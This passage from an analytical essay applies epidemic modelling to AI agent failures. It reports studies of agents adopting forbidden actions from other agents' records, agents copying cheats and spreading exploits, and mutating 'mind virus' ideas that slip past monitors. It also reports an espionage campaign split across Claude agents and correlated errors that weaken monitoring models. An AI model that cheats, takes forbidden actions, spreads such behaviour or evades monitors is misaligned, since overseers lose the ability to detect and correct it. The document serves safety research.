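Here d is the average number of sessions that receive material from an infected session before it recovers, and q is the chance that each recipient adopts the behaviour.

A team at the Chinese company Tencent tested adoption with 20 scenarios. In each, an agent received the record of an unfinished task in which another agent had been about to take a forbidden action, and was told to continue. Four model set-ups took the forbidden action in 40 to 95 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. If q, the share of reached sessions that adopt the unsafe behaviour, were 40 to 95 per cent, the behaviour could keep spreading once each infected session reached more than about 1.1 to 2.5 others.

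Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R₀ from their benchmark, because they did not measure how often agents pass material on or how quickly they recover. The normal tasks also give little evidence of how often unsafe behaviour starts on its own, because a set-up with no failures in 20 tasks could still fail up to 14 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. An outside investigation counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. Contagion could explain this, but Wu and colleagues accept that the agents might instead have found the board independently or through information common to all their tasks.

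In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested repeated transmission more directly. They used an automated search to develop messages that would persuade an agent to adopt an idea, save it in its files and pass it on. They then followed each idea through up to ten successive agents, wiping each agent's conversation memory between sessions. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others, which is equivalent to R above one.

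Some ideas kept spreading while their content changed. One began as an argument for AI rights and ended as a practice in which each agent treated the next as a real mind. A monitor that searched for the original argument could report zero cases while a later version was still spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the risk "real but currently limited", partly because a short warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune.

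*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) surveys several recent models that use similar mathematics to describe how errors spread, including one with an estimated transmission rate between each pair of agents. So far, this work explains how an outbreak could happen better than it forecasts how often one will. It may become more important, since Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could outnumber those between people before anyone understands how to make the agents' interactions go well.

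### Shared flaws

Copies of a model can also fail together without communicating, because they have the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). An input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI, and each copy fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the company will see about one failure a day. If a shared flaw makes all the copies fail on the same day, the average is still one a day, but there is a 90 per cent chance of no failures in the first 100 days. An analyst who treated those 100,000 copy-days without a failure as independent would put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, but the true rate is 33 times that bound. Treating them as only 100 independent trials gives a bound of 3 per cent, which is valid but too high to be much use.

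Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. On one set of tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers may have been in the models' training data.

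*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such results depend on how much agreement the analyst would expect from independent models. Many models get some questions wrong because the questions are hard, and with a different baseline, the excess agreement can virtually disappear. This is good reason to doubt that models are unusually alike, but shared errors are a safety problem even if difficult inputs fully explain them. A monitoring model that tends to fail on the same cases as the agent it watches will catch fewer failures than its average performance suggests.

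A cluster of AI failures could come from contagion between agents or from a flaw they share, and investigators can't tell which from the number of failures alone. Separating the agents would stop contagion but would not fix a shared flaw. In New Zealand, genome sequencing helped officials decide which cases belonged to the same outbreak. For AI failures, investigators would probably need logs of what each agent had read, because similar wording or code is unreliable evidence that failures are connected. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

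Some failures cannot be attributed to any single agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had separate Claude agents carry them out. Testing one agent at a time could miss such a failure, however many trials the tests included. The epidemic models start from individual cases, so they have no good equivalent for this kind of failure.

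### New models and imported variants

A new model can change a failure rate without any sign in earlier counts, much as an imported variant can change R. The table shows how much the hallucination rate changed in three releases.

| New model | Earlier model's rate | New model's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50% | 59% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra's release come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and predate a change in the questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored higher than their predecessors on the firm's index of general ability but guessed wrongly more often, so a forecaster can't assume that a more capable model will fail less often in every way.

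New models also arrive quickly. Google released four in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, a four-week forecast of failures across Google's models would probably span at least one release. By comparison, the American COVID-19 scenarios that unforeseen variants overtook had lasted 22 weeks on average.

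Forecasters of AI failures have some advantages over epidemic forecasters. A company knows when it will release a model, can test it first and can withdraw it if it behaves badly. Deployment simulation is one way to test a model before release, and health officials had no equally direct way to test the next variant. But a new tool or a new kind of use can also change the failure rate, and the developer may not know about either in advance.

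### Measuring risk before a failure

Because Australian modellers knew how the virus spread and could measure people's behaviour, they could estimate transmission potential even when there were no current cases. The closest equivalent for AI would be an estimate that combines an agent's tendency to behave unsafely, its opportunities to do so and the strength of the safeguards around it.

For AI failures that spread, the comparison with epidemics can be fairly specific. Pairing epidemic quantities with AI ones is still an analogy, although Wu and colleagues include similar quantities in their model.

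| Measured in Australia | Possible AI equivalent | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts between people | How often agents read each other's work | Researchers have found possible channels but not measured their use |
| Risk per contact | Chance of copying unsafe behaviour | Ranges from zero to nearly 100% across models and tasks |
| Delay before isolation | Time before an agent corrects itself or someone stops it | No good estimates for real systems |
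| Cases from the first wave | Records of earlier outbreaks among agents | Few records, mostly held by companies |

Wu and colleagues looked for channels in 14 public set-ups for running agents. In one, two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data under the default settings. This shows that contact was possible, whereas Australia's surveys measured how many contacts people actually had.

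The lack of past failures is a more serious problem. Golding and colleagues could calibrate their model on first-wave cases, but AI developers have no comparable set of grave failures and cannot reasonably wait for one to accumulate.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes a model closer to the Australian approach. It combines measurements of how each agent responds to errors to predict how errors will spread through the whole system. Experiments with several AI models and ways of organising agents support its predictions of how much errors spread in one system compared with another. These predictions could help a developer choose the safer of two designs, but estimating how often a serious failure will occur also requires knowing how often errors begin.

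For failures that don't spread, the nearest equivalent is elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the failure. Researchers can sometimes calculate it without seeing a failure. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from small tests, most of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the actual value. This is useful evidence that the method works for specified failures in single answers, but much weaker evidence that it works for an agent that uses real tools for hours.

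Researchers also know less about why models fail than epidemiologists knew about how infections spread. Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy a cheat. They may take its acceptance as permission, or the record may show them a method that works. In a small open model, Vaid measured internal activity on a scale where zero represents working alone and one represents being told that cheating was allowed. Agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels, but the confidence intervals overlap. The experiments that changed only the label support the permission explanation more strongly. However, many agents also copied rejected cheats, so permission can't be the whole explanation.

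### Responses to early failures

In both fields, people respond to early failures, which changes the rate that forecasters are trying to predict. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. The timing of warnings also mattered. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent if the record had already marked it as accepted.

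AI researchers can measure the effects of an intervention more directly than epidemiologists could. Binny and colleagues had to simulate what would have happened if New Zealand had locked down on another date. Vaid could run similar networks with and without warnings and compare the results. A developer could test a safeguard this way if the test resembled the real system closely enough. The developer could then simultaneously change every copy of a model that it hosts, while a lockdown depends on millions of people following the rules.

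However, developers may have much less time to respond when a behaviour spreads among agents. Australian forecasters issued predictions every week, but DeepMind's agents spread their exploit in 27 minutes. For an outbreak that fast, a developer would need automatic safeguards. It would also need to estimate in advance how far the behaviour could spread under different conditions, which is closer to scenario modelling than to weekly forecasting.

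Responding to a failure also makes the later record harder to interpret. If a developer retrains a model after one serious failure, a month without another may be due to the retraining or to chance. Running the old and new versions on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations if the failure is common enough to appear in the test.
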